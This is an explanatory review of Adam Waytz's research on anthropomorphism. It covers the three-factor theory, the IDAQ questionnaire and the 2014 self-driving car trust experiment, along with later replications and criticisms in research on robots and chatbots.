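# Adam Waytz's research on anthropomorphism: its influence and its critics in the study of robots and AI

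## The three-factor theory and its use in research on robots and chatbots

Adam Waytz is a psychologist at Northwestern University who studies why people see humanlike minds in things that are not human, from pets and gods to alarm clocks and cars. He did most of that work with Nicholas Epley and the loneliness researcher John Cacioppo, and three pieces of it come up often in research on robots, chatbots and self-driving cars. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory of when people do this. In *Who sees human*, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) introduced the IDAQ, a questionnaire that measures who does it most. In 2014, Waytz, Joy Heafner and Epley used a driving simulator to test whether a name and a voice would make people trust a self-driving car more.

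Anthropomorphism is the attribution of humanlike characteristics, above all a humanlike mind, to something that is not human. In *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010) distinguish two aspects of mind, agency, which is the capacity to plan and act, and experience, which is the capacity to sense and feel. A chess program might strike someone as having plenty of agency but no experience. The distinction matters morally because people tend to grant rights to things they think can feel and assign blame to things they think can plan.

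Anthropomorphism is something users do, while humanlike cues, such as a voice, a name, a cartoon face or the word "I", are features of the design. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, which surveys 22 papers on the ethics of humanlike chatbots. Much writing on chatbots blurs it, and "an anthropomorphic chatbot" can mean one with humanlike cues or one that users anthropomorphize. But a designer can add many cues without leading users to anthropomorphize a chatbot, and people shout at cars that have no such cues.

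### The three factors

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo wanted to explain why the same person will plead with a frozen laptop at one time and treat it as an object at another. Their theory proposes three factors, one about how people think and two about what they want.

The cognitive factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being a bat or a language model, so when they have to guess what an unfamiliar thing will do, knowledge about humans comes to mind first. They can correct that first guess if they know how the thing works and care enough to do so. The theory predicts that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit. It seems to fit better when the thing resembles a human. In their 2010 review, Waytz and colleagues cite studies in which people saw more mind in things that looked humanlike or just moved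 at a humanlike speed. Distraction also increases anthropomorphism because it interferes with the correction. Distracted adults are more likely to explain natural events by purpose and to accept, for example, that the sun radiates in order to nurture life.

Effectance motivation is the wish to explain and predict what a thing does. In his chapter *Making meaning by seeing human*, Waytz traces the term to the psychologist Robert White, who used it in 1959 for the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a driver who thinks nothing of a car when it starts but gets angry at it when it doesn't, which makes sense only if the car has a mind. People usually explain things that act on their own by their intentions and desires, so they do the same when a mechanical explanation fails. It follows that unpredictable things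 should attract more anthropomorphism than predictable ones, and that people who badly want control should anthropomorphize more than people who don't.

The third factor is sociality motivation, the wish for social contact. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that lonely people look for someone to connect with, much as hungry people look for food. If no person is available, a pet or a gadget that seems to have a mind might be a substitute. So lonely people should anthropomorphize more than people with enough company.

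A woman who has just moved to a city where she knows nobody might spend her evenings talking to a chatbot. On Monday it helps her write an angry letter to her landlord, but on Tuesday it declines a nearly identical request and suggests that she sleep on it. Throughout, it writes "I think" and "I'd be careful here". The "I" makes her knowledge of people seem to apply, because until recently only people wrote to her that way. She needs an explanation for Tuesday's refusal, and "it's worried about me" gives her one immediately, along with something to try next, which is to reassure it. She would also quite like someone to worry about her. A software engineer with a busy social life could get the same two replies and attribute the difference to randomness in how the model picks its words.

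The three factors in that example have different sources. The "I" comes from the design and the loneliness from the user, while the unpredictability depends on both, since the refusal is baffling only to someone who lacks the engineer's explanation. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo did not weight the factors, so their theory can be used to predict whether each one raises or lowers anthropomorphism, but not how strongly this woman will anthropomorphize compared with a less lonely one whose machine behaves more strangely.

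### Do lonely people anthropomorphize more?

The sociality prediction is the most famous of the three and the most contested. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, tested it in three studies. In the first, which was correlational, people reported how lonely they were and rated gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away so that the sleeper has to get up. Lonelier people credited the gadgets with more humanlike traits, such as free will. In the other two studies, the researchers made people feel lonely, in one case by telling them that a psychological test predicted a bleak social future for them. Participants in the lonely conditions then expressed more belief in supernatural agents such as God and saw more humanlike traits in pets. Further comparisons suggested that these effects came from loneliness rather than from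 bad mood in general. A companion article by Epley, Waytz and Akalis (2008), *When We Need a Human*, again found that lonelier people anthropomorphized familiar pets more.

An independent group at McGill University found the same correlation eight years later. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) repeated the gadget study with 178 people, a larger sample than the original. They also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphize less, as one would expect if a social need drives the habit and the reminder eases that need. Attachment anxiety, which combines a craving for closeness with a fear of abandonment and a constant watch for social signals, predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. This refines the loneliness explanation, since anxiously attached people are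 always looking for company and many lonely people have stopped.

Robot researchers also found support for the theory. In *Loneliness Makes the Heart Grow Fonder (of Robots)* (2013), Friederike Eyssel and Natalia Reich induced loneliness in some participants, who then anthropomorphized a robot with a humanlike face more than the other participants did. But in three later studies in China by Dang and Liu, people who felt more socially connected were more likely to see human traits in robots, as Hedrih (2023) reports in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*. Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2022), in *Technology as a social companion*, complained that hardly anyone had integrated the findings of these single studies.

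In the largest test so far, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) reused the 2008 gadgets with 885 Americans and added pets and supernatural beings. The study was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before any data existed, so the researchers could not choose an analysis based on its results. They found weak-to-no support for the loneliness link. Chambers (2024), the editor who handled the report, called it a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* and noted that other studies since 2008 had produced mixed results, especially those that tried to induce loneliness.

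A study of 178 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.21, while a study of 885 has the same chance of detecting one as small as about 0.09. Any tendency for lonely Americans to attribute more mind to gadgets, as these questionnaires measure it, is probably slight.

The measures could be at fault, though, as the replicators acknowledge in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*. Many answers were at the bottom of the scale, and a measure on which nearly everyone scores close to zero cannot correlate well with anything. Ratings of different kinds of things barely correlated with each other, although they should all have reflected the same tendency. The gadgets were also sixteen years old by the time of the replication. The replicators reasonably reply to this last point that critics fault a failed replication whether it keeps the old materials or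 updates them.

So the evidence for a correlation between chronic loneliness and seeing minds in gadgets is weak. Whether a sudden feeling of isolation makes people anthropomorphize is still an open question, because Xiao and colleagues tested only the correlation and did not repeat the experiments. The factor in the theory is the wish for social contact. Loneliness was only a proxy for it, and attachment anxiety may be a better measure.

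### Unpredictable machines

The effectance prediction has held up better. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested it by making a gadget seem less predictable in some studies and giving people a stronger incentive to master it in others. Both changes raised anthropomorphism. In a brain scanner, thinking about unpredictable gadgets also engaged processes similar to those people use when they think about other people's minds. This counts against the idea that participants were only using a figure of speech, although similar brain activity does not show that the thinking is identical.

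A final study asked whether anthropomorphizing satisfies the wish that prompts it. According to Live Science's *The Real Reason We Dress Pets Like People*, some people wrote essays about everyday objects as if they were humanlike, while others wrote about them as objects. The first group said afterwards that they felt they understood the objects better, but writing about an alarm clock as moody doesn't teach anyone how alarm clocks work. Similarly, someone who decides that her chatbot is worried about her may predict its behavior less accurately than she did before.

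Researchers outside the original group, with no stake in the theory, also found support for the role of control. Eyssel, Dieta Kuchenbrandt and Simon Bobinger reported in 2011 that people who expected to meet a robot anthropomorphized it more if its behavior was unpredictable. The 2024 replication that found little support for the loneliness prediction also found that people anthropomorphized gadgets more when they judged them less controllable. The 2024 result is a correlation, however, and a wish for control may not explain it. A clock that rolls off the nightstand under its own power is hard to control, but people might anthropomorphize it because it looks a bit alive.

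### What current chatbot research does with the theory

Hundreds of papers on chatbots cite *On seeing human*, but few of them test its theory. A test has to vary or measure at least one of the three factors in users and check whether anthropomorphism changes with it. Two recent papers illustrate how the rest use the theory.

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 who used chatbots built on large language models. They grouped the reported prompts for anthropomorphism into themes, then compared the themes with the three factors. They matched humanlike personas, with backstories, voices and the word "I" (19 studies), to elicited agent knowledge. They matched supportive companionship, such as a chatbot introducing itself as "your AI friend" (16 studies), to sociality motivation, and adaptive help with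 a task (14 studies) to effectance motivation. A fourth theme, children's responses to characters such as penguins, talking trees and cartoon cats (ten studies), did not fit. They treat it as an extension of the theory because these characters call up knowledge about fantasy creatures.

This works well as a classification but is thin evidence, because only 3 of the 35 studies were purely quantitative, most were short, and the review was never meant to estimate an effect. One of the matches is also odd. Jayathilake and Ma say that adaptive help engages effectance motivation by *reducing* uncertainty. In the 2007 theory, uncertainty increases that motivation, so a patient tutor that is easy to follow should give a child less reason to imagine a mind behind it. Companionship has a similar problem, because a friendly persona is a feature of the chatbot, while the theory's prediction concerns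 how much the child wants a friend. Testing that prediction would require comparing lonely children with less lonely ones using the same chatbot.

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, ran a careful experiment in which 162 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot kept a friendly, moderately formal style throughout. For the other half, software analyzed the user's last five messages at every turn and prompted the chatbot to match their style. Separately, participants either had no avatar for the chatbot, picked one of seven ready-made animals, or described an animal for an image generator to draw.

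Brandt and Wang expected the mimicking chatbot to do better, but people rated the steady one as more humanlike, more personal and more satisfying. They also rated it as more adaptive (4.14 against 3.74 on a five-point scale, d = 0.48), which is the paradox in the paper's title. The differences were modest, and style had no significant effect on four of the seven main outcomes, including trust. People who had designed their own avatar reported more rapport than people who had picked one from the gallery (3.96 against 3.53), but neither group differed significantly from people who had no avatar, so a designer could apparently do as well by leaving it out.

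Brandt and Wang's experiment didn't directly test the effectance prediction, although the result seems to contradict it. The chatbot with the shifting style was presumably less predictable, and people found it less humanlike. But Brandt and Wang cite the theory only as background and never manipulated its factors. They didn't ask how predictable the chatbot seemed or how much anyone wanted to predict it, and their explanation, that the shifting style made the character feel incoherent, comes from exploratory analysis. The experiment does suggest a limit that the 2007 theory leaves vague. A gadget that malfunctions may seem to have a will of its own, but a conversation partner whose manner keeps changing may stop seeming like a distinct individual. A follow-up could separate these effects by varying what the chatbot does while keeping the way it talks constant.

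### Objections

One would expect people who build these systems to complain that the theory describes the user and hardly describes the machine. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe it as deliberately agnostic about what triggers the three factors, which can be an interface cue or chronic loneliness. They want to supplement the theory with features outside the chat window, such as whether an AI agent has its own phone number or belongs to a group chat with the user's friends. Borges built such an agent, Liv, and put it in his own group chats for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. The evidence is one builder's record and twelve interviews, and Borges and Gill call it preliminary.

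In the theory's defense, it already includes cues, under elicited agent knowledge, and half of the causes in the 2010 review by Waytz and colleagues lie in the thing perceived. But designers can't use it to predict what a particular cue will do. Borges and Gill point to experiments by Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl in which nonverbal cues, a category that includes typing indicators and emoticons, lowered anthropomorphism on their own but raised it when combined with other humanlike cues. Nobody could have predicted this from the three factors. The theory also barely covers how an interaction develops, and a user's hundredth conversation with a chatbot may not work like the first.

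Nicolas Spatola, Serena Marchesi and Agnieszka Wykowska object that the standard view of anthropomorphism is a Western one. In a 2022 article they reported two studies with participants from several cultures, in which animist beliefs, roughly the belief that objects and natural things have spirits, shaped people's general tendencies and through them what people attributed to robots. In the second study, Western participants' view of robots depended more on seeing them as human, and East Asian participants' view more on granting them a mind. The abstract of "On Seeing Human", the 2007 paper that introduced the three-factor theory, does list culture among the influences about which the theory makes testable predictions, and culture could easily change which knowledge comes to mind first. But this doesn't answer the harder part of the objection, which is that if people can grant a robot a mind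 without first likening it to a person, knowledge about humans doesn't explain why they do so. Jayathilake and Ma's penguins and talking trees raise the same doubt.

Researchers disagree most deeply over whether people who treat a robot socially believe anything about its mind. An older line of research, known as Computers Are Social Actors, holds that people apply social rules to machines mindlessly, such as being polite to a computer out of habit. That effect may be fading. Borges and Gill cite a 2023 replication by Heyselaar in which people no longer applied social rules to desktop computers. Johanna Seibt and colleagues proposed the word "sociomorphing" in 2020 for cases in which a person perceives the social capacities a robot really has, such as taking turns, without projecting human ones onto it. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argued in 2023 that people take social robots as *depictions*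 of social agents, much as they take a puppet. A child who talks to a puppet plays along with the character while knowing there is a hand inside.

In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo had already counted "as if" thinking as a weak form of anthropomorphism, different from sincere belief in strength but not in kind. This protects their theory from the objection that people are only playing along, but makes it harder to test. If playing along counts, then so does almost any friendly word to a machine, and it is hard to say what would show that a lonely person talking to a chatbot was *not* anthropomorphizing it. Clark and Fischer's view suggests looking at what people do when the pretence would require a sacrifice, such as paying to spare a robot from damage. Asking people to rate how far an alarm clock has free will cannot settle the matter, since someone who means it and someone who is playing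 along may circle the same number.

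## The IDAQ questionnaire and the dispute over what it measures

The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) has 15 items, each of which asks to what extent something has intentions, free will, consciousness, emotions or a mind of its own. Five items concern animals ("To what extent does the average fish have free will?"), five concern technology ("To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?") and five concern the rest of nature ("To what extent does the wind have intentions?").

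People answer each item on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). Researchers usually add up the answers to 15 items, so totals run from 0 to 150. Dacey and Coane (2023), in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, used the full 30-item form. The other 15 items are about qualities that don't require a mind, such as how durable a forest is, and help researchers identify people who give high numbers to everything.

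In the 2010 paper that introduced the questionnaire, Waytz and colleagues reported that individual differences in anthropomorphism are stable and predict how much moral care people extend to something, how much trust and responsibility they place in it, and how far it influences their behavior. According to Dacey and Coane's summary, people with high scores judge the destruction of machines and plants more harshly and report more trust in machines. But these judgments and reports of trust are also questionnaire answers, which are weaker evidence than what people do when a machine gives them advice.

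Later studies measured how well the IDAQ's items fit together, using the standard statistic, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha normally falls between 0 and 1 and rises as people's answers to different items agree more. Researchers generally want at least 0.7. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, a brain-scanning study, reported an alpha of 0.80, and *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reported 0.87.

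The pandemic study also used a different questionnaire with a similar name, the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which Neave and colleagues published in 2015. Its 20 items cover habits and childhood memories, such as whether a toy ever seemed to be in a bad mood. Results from one questionnaire don't necessarily apply to the other.

### Three people who score 40

Suppose a vet gives 8 to every animal item and 0 to the rest, for a total of 40. Her neighbor thinks animals act only on instinct but suspects somewhat that machines and natural things such as mountains have inner lives, so he gives the animals 0 and everything else 4. He also scores 40. A robot researcher who saw only the totals would expect them to react to a robot in the same way, although only the neighbor has shown any sign of seeing a mind in a machine.

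Scoring animals separately from everything else solves the problem in this case, but it doesn't help with a hiker who gives 8 to the mountain, the ocean, the tree, the wind and the environment, and 0 to all the animals and machines. Her non-animal score is 40, the same as the neighbor's.

Some robot researchers therefore use only the five technology items. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, an experiment with industrial robots, included them to account for differences between participants. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, which examined whether people see robots as male or female, the five items had an alpha of 0.74 in English and 0.70 in German. Alpha tends to rise with the number of items, so these values are respectable for such a short scale. They imply an average correlation between items of about 0.32 to 0.36, compared with 0.21 to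 0.31 for the full questionnaire in the two samples above, so the technology items are at least as consistent with one another as the full set.

The drawback is that hardly anyone scores high, as in the loneliness replication. The German participants averaged 9.4 out of 50 and the English-speaking participants 11.6, or about 2 per item.

### A 69 percent rating

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rated the development of the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) at 69 percent. It met 9 of their 13 criteria, including tests of reliability and validity. The four unmet criteria concern how Waytz and colleagues got from 40 initial items to the final set. The reviewers wanted at least ten participants per initial item, or 400 people. They also wanted the full list of initial items, the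 reason for choosing the number of groups the items were sorted into, and figures showing how strongly each item belonged to its group. The 2010 paper did not list the ten discarded items, so readers can't judge whether dropping them made the questionnaire look tidier than it was.

Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026) explain in *The human-robot interaction scale database* that a questionnaire earns a point when the paper reports meeting a criterion, so the rating depends partly on how thoroughly the paper was written up. They advise against choosing a questionnaire by its rating alone, but they are more worried about researchers who invent or alter questionnaires without testing them. They cite an analysis of papers from two robotics conferences between 2015 and 2021, in which 815 of the 889 papers that used questionnaires relied on custom ones. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional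 guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* also customized the IDAQ, using a version about robots called the "IDAQ-R". Such a version is more relevant to robots, but the original's validation doesn't automatically apply to it.

The child version, the IDAQ-CF, got a rating of 100 percent. Severson and Lemm published it in 2016 with 12 items in simpler language. It asks whether a robot knows what it is, instead of whether the robot has consciousness. According to the HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF*, children first answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down card, and those who say yes then choose among bars of increasing height to show how much. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3. Severson and Lemm also compared the child and adult versions by giving both to 304 adults. The reviewers did note that the paper contains very little about how the two researchers reworded the adult items.

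### Strange questions and correct answers

Plainer wording might help adults as well. David et al. (2025), in *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, complain that the IDAQ asks about philosophical concepts and that many people will find a question about the ocean's consciousness unreasonable. Such people may answer 0 even if they talk to their houseplants. Someone who thinks nobody has free will would also answer 0 when asked about a fish's free will, and because the questionnaire has no item about humans, researchers couldn't tell that this person denies free will to humans too.

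David et al. showed 500 adults a picture of a crocheted cactus and asked them to rate simple statements about it, such as whether it could get lonely. They expected less extreme results than with older questionnaires, but between 51 and 90 percent chose the lowest answer on each statement. About half granted the cactus at least a little happiness or sadness, while only a tenth thought it could do anything on purpose. In a second sample, offering three answer options instead of four made the answers only somewhat less lopsided. So the IDAQ's strange wording can't fully explain its low scores. Most adults apparently don't believe that objects have minds, or won't admit to believing it on a form.

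The animal items have the opposite problem, because a high answer may be correct. Amici, Gomez-Melara and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries*, used an expanded IDAQ to study how people see animals. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Education, religion or contact with animals influence the human traits* (2025), the animal cognition researcher Antonio Osuna Mascaró objected that their version mixes mistaken beliefs with well-supported ones. There is solid evidence that other species have intentions and feel pain. He argued that if educated people attribute less autonomy to animals, researchers should ask why education makes people deny capacities that animals have.

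The original questionnaire is open to the same objection, since a zoologist who gives a cheetah 10 for emotions gets a more anthropomorphic score. Waytz and colleagues could reply that they set out to measure how readily people attribute minds, whether or not those attributions are correct. That is a fair defense of the score as a description, but a less convincing one of adding the items together. The zoologist's view of cheetahs comes from evidence and is a poor guide to how she will judge a talking robot.

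Cultural differences also make IDAQ scores harder to interpret. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites a study in which adults in China and India scored higher than adults in the United States. The difference could reflect what people learn about nature and spirits as much as any personal readiness to see minds.

### A rival scale

Robot researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology argued in 2019 that the IDAQ measures too narrow a part of anthropomorphism. It covers only mental capacities, leaving out how something looks and moves, and it asks about very specific things. They doubted that a person's opinion on whether a fish has free will could explain or predict how that person responds to a social robot.

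They proposed to measure anthropomorphism with the Rasch model, a statistical model that places people and questionnaire items on the same scale. Suppose θ is a person's tendency to anthropomorphize, δ is the difficulty of attributing some characteristic to a robot, and p is the probability that the person attributes it. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

The probability is 50 percent when θ equals δ and about 73 percent when θ is one unit higher. The model also requires the order of difficulty to be the same for everyone, so a person who thinks a robot can reason morally should generally also think it can see.

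In their first study, 124 people read a short description of a robot and answered yes or no to 37 statements about it. The statements' order of difficulty was nearly identical in two halves of the sample (r = 0.97). In the second study, 131 people watched a video of a robot and completed a shorter version of the scale along with two older measures. One was the anthropomorphism part of the Godspeed questionnaire, on which people place a robot between pairs of words such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". The other was a set of six questions from Waytz's work about whether the robot has intentions, emotions and so on.

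The new scale correlated 0.46 with the six questions and only 0.22 with Godspeed. Neither correlation is high enough to treat the measures as interchangeable, so researchers can report that "anthropomorphism" rose in two experiments when they measured rather different things. The higher figure also counts against the complaint about narrowness, since the questions about mental capacities correlated more strongly with the broad scale than the questions about appearance did. But it doesn't vindicate the IDAQ, because the six questions concern the robot itself, and the Eindhoven team never tested whether people's opinions about other things, such as fish, predict their responses to robots.

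In their third study, they told 202 people that they were playing a bargaining game with humans, robots, computers or an algorithm. This time the order of difficulty matched the first study's much less closely (r = 0.58), partly because people were less willing to say that an algorithm or a computer could walk or pick things up. The scale separated humans from machines but did not reliably distinguish robots, computers and algorithms from one another. The team had questioned whether the IDAQ could compare different kinds of things, but their own scale had trouble doing so too.

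### Predicting reactions to robots and chatbots

A survey about robot pets suggests that IDAQ scores reveal something about how people react to machines, though they should reveal little if the Eindhoven team is right about the fish. Macdonald, Fiani and colleagues (2026), in *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, showed 163 people videos of five robots, including a robotic seal and a vacuum cleaner, and asked how receptive they would be to each as a household pet. Younger people with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphize were more likely to be receptive, and they also saw the robots as more likeable, animate and intelligent. By contrast, scores on a short test of the Big Five personality traits did not correlate significantly with how people perceived the robots.

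There is less evidence on chatbots, and it is mixed. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) examined how people respond to language models that write in African American English or queer slang instead of standard American English. IDAQ scores had little or no correlation with how participants perceived the models or how much they reported relying on them. One explanation in the paper is that participants only got answers to questions, which gave them little opportunity to see the model as a companion.

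People's general tendency to anthropomorphize does seem to matter more when they use a chatbot for companionship. *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings* (Folk, 2025) investigated whether differences in anthropomorphism predict who connects emotionally with a chatbot, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Folk and colleagues in which those differences did. A person's general tendency might therefore affect how close she feels to a chatbot after a conversation without affecting whether she takes its advice on a factual question. Testing that would require giving the same people both kinds of task.

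A questionnaire may also miss reactions that people don't notice in themselves. Dacey and Coane showed participants an animal that looked happy or sad, then asked them to classify a word as positive or negative. People made more mistakes when the word clashed with the animal's apparent mood, as they would with a human face, but their IDAQ scores did not predict the size of this effect. In the first experiment, older adults scored lower on the questionnaire than younger ones (39.8 against 53.2) but showed the stronger effect. The lack of correlation is weak evidence against the IDAQ, because each person in the first experiment saw only three or four pairs of each kind, too few to measure one individual's reaction precisely.

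Researchers can ask about the chatbot directly instead of about fish. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologize, adapted questions from Waytz's work to ask whether chatbots have intentions, desires, beliefs and emotions. These questions are more relevant, but the answers depend on the chatbot as well as on the person, so they can't show whether someone who already tended to anthropomorphize was more likely to become attached to it.

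The technology items are also dated. They mention cars, television sets, robots and computers, and *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) still uses the same wording. In 2010, someone asked whether the average computer had a mind of its own probably pictured a desktop machine, whereas someone asked today may picture a chatbot that writes "I think" and argues back. If scores on that item have risen, people may have become more inclined to anthropomorphize, or they may just be picturing a different machine. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking half of a sample about a computer with no internet connection and the other half about a chatbot.

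## Experiments on whether people trust a humanlike machine more

After studying who anthropomorphizes, Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested the effects of anthropomorphism in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). They predicted that drivers would trust a self-driving car more if it seemed to have a humanlike mind, much as a patient would trust a thoughtful doctor more than a thoughtless one.

They put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned each to one of three cars. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The last group had the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a recorded female voice that explained the car's features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. In the unnamed self-driving car, an experimenter gave this information from much the same script.

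Everyone drove two courses and rated the car after the first. About six minutes into the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable, although one person in the ordinary car avoided it. They reasoned that people who trust their car stay calmer, so they recorded how much each driver's heart rate rose and had 42 students rate from video how startled the drivers looked. Afterwards the drivers said how much the car, its designers and its manufacturer were to blame and whether any of them deserved punishment.

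The anthropomorphism ratings below run from 0 to 10. The other measures are standardized, so zero is roughly the average of all participants.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Plain self-driving car | Iris | Iris against the plain self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | higher, d = 0.65 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | higher, d = 0.48 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | no significant difference (p = .14) |
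| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | higher, d = 0.68 |
| Blame | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | lower, d = 0.44 |

The overall trust score averages eight questionnaire items and two bodily measures, heart rate and startle. The bodily measures account for nearly half of Iris's advantage. People did not report significantly more trust in Iris than in the plain self-driving car. The difference was in the predicted direction, but with about 33 people per group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size. Summaries tend to omit this detail. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* says the Iris group "reported more trust", and *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites the experiment as showing greater trust, without qualification.

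Waytz and colleagues call calmness in the crash a behavioral measure of trust, but it is quite different from reliance. Trust is the belief that a system will do its job well, and reliance is acting on that belief, for instance by taking its advice or leaving it to drive. People don't choose how far to jump when a car hits them, and a smaller jump might mean that the driver trusted the car or just that a recorded voice was soothing. People also said they trusted the plain self-driving car far more than the ordinary one (d = 0.98), but they were no calmer in it during the crash, although they should have been if calmness measures trust. A more direct test would have been how long people left the self-driving features on, which the article doesn't report.

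### What the design can show

The name, the gender and the voice all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In the plain car, an experimenter read the script, which sensibly gave both groups roughly the same information. But this meant comparing a talking car with a talking researcher, and some people may be tenser when a researcher is talking to them.

The measure of anthropomorphism is a bigger problem. Its four items had people rate the car's intelligence, its awareness of its surroundings, its foresight and its skill at planning a route. Someone who doesn't think a car has a mind could still give a good navigation system 9 out of 10 for planning a route. None of the items covered emotions or consciousness. If these are partly ratings of competence, we should expect them to correlate with trust in the car's competence.

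The same difficulty affects the mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether the type of car affected trust through anthropomorphism. Waytz and colleagues coded the ordinary car as 0, the plain self-driving car as 1 and Iris as 2, which treats adding self-driving and adding a name and voice as equal steps on a single scale. But self-driving raised the anthropomorphism ratings by 3.2 points, and Iris's extra features raised them by only 1.4. The result could largely reflect the unsurprising belief that a car that drives itself is smarter than one that doesn't. An analysis of the two self-driving groups alone would have been more informative.

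The car's reliability never varied either. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's reliability, so an experiment in which the car always drives equally well can't show whether a voice helps people judge when to trust it. If a voice made people trust a bad car more, that would be dangerous. General Motors and the University of Chicago's business school funded the study. General Motors had an obvious interest in making drivers trust a car more and blame its maker less, though that is no reason to doubt the numbers.

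These objections come from reading the article's methods; published criticisms are more general. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) point out that making a machine look humanlike changes several beliefs about its mind at once, so any effect on trust could have several explanations. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) argue that humanlike features do little unless they carry useful information.

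Carter and colleagues tested this with 98 students who identified ships through a simulated periscope, helped by an automated adviser called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze, and always wrong in fog. It appeared as a humanoid robot to some students and as a camera lens to others. Its voice was flat, rose and fell at random, or rose only on the part of the answer that was wrong, as a person's might when unsure. Students rated the robot image and both of the varying voices as more humanlike, but only the voice that rose on wrong answers improved their trust and their judgment of when to accept SAM's advice. The random voice was a clever control because it sounded humanlike but gave no clue to whether SAM was right.

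This doesn't refute the 2014 result, since SAM had a name, a sex and a human voice in every condition, so the experiment never tested the features that Iris had. The meaningful rise also marked SAM's errors perfectly, and a warning light might have done just as well. (Anyone who reads Carter and colleagues for a summary of the Iris experiment should know that they have it backwards, with startle and heart rate going up.)

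Waytz and colleagues have an answer to the complaint about their four items. They distinguished trust in someone's competence from trust in their benevolence, integrity or predictability, and made a prediction only about competence. By their reasoning, a military robot should seem *more* lethal if it seems able to think. They also count planning and anticipating as part of a humanlike mind, so some overlap with competence is deliberate. That makes the theory consistent, but it also makes the finding more modest than the claim in the article's title that anthropomorphism increases trust. The experiment supports something closer to the claim that people are more confident in a car that seems better at thinking about driving.

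They expected Iris to get less blame only because the other driver was clearly at fault. They said that if the car had been able to avoid the crash, they would have expected people to give it more credit.

### Later experiments with cars

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later work, *"Warning!" Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also involves a crash. It reports three online experiments with 296, 199 and 192 people in the UK. Participants watched a video of a self-driving car that pulled out to pass a stopped bus and hit a pedestrian who had walked in front of it. In half the versions, a small humanoid robot called Nao appeared to sit on the dashboard. The car's assistant either chatted in the first person ("we are", "I am"), gave the same updates in the third person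 ("the vehicle is") or stayed silent.

In the first experiment, the robot had no significant effect on trust or blame. Third-person updates reduced blame compared with silence, but first-person chat didn't. Some participants complained that the assistant kept announcing that it was looking for opportunities to overtake, which probably didn't help their opinion of it after the car hit somebody.

In the second experiment, Wallbridge and colleagues had the robot announce that it was *not* looking for opportunities to overtake until the bus had stopped. This time people trusted the car more with the robot than without it, but only on a single question. Two longer trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. According to the abstract, there were again no effects on blame, but the results show that people blamed the car more when the robot sat there silently.

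In the third experiment, people watched the car deal safely with four stopped buses before the crash. Their trust rose with each bus, then fell sharply after the crash. At that point, neither the robot nor the style of talking had a significant overall effect on trust or blame, although when the assistant was chatty, trust fell further with the robot than without it. The robot turned its head to speak, and one participant found it "a bit disconcerting when the AV took its eyes off the road", while acknowledging that the car didn't see through the robot's eyes.

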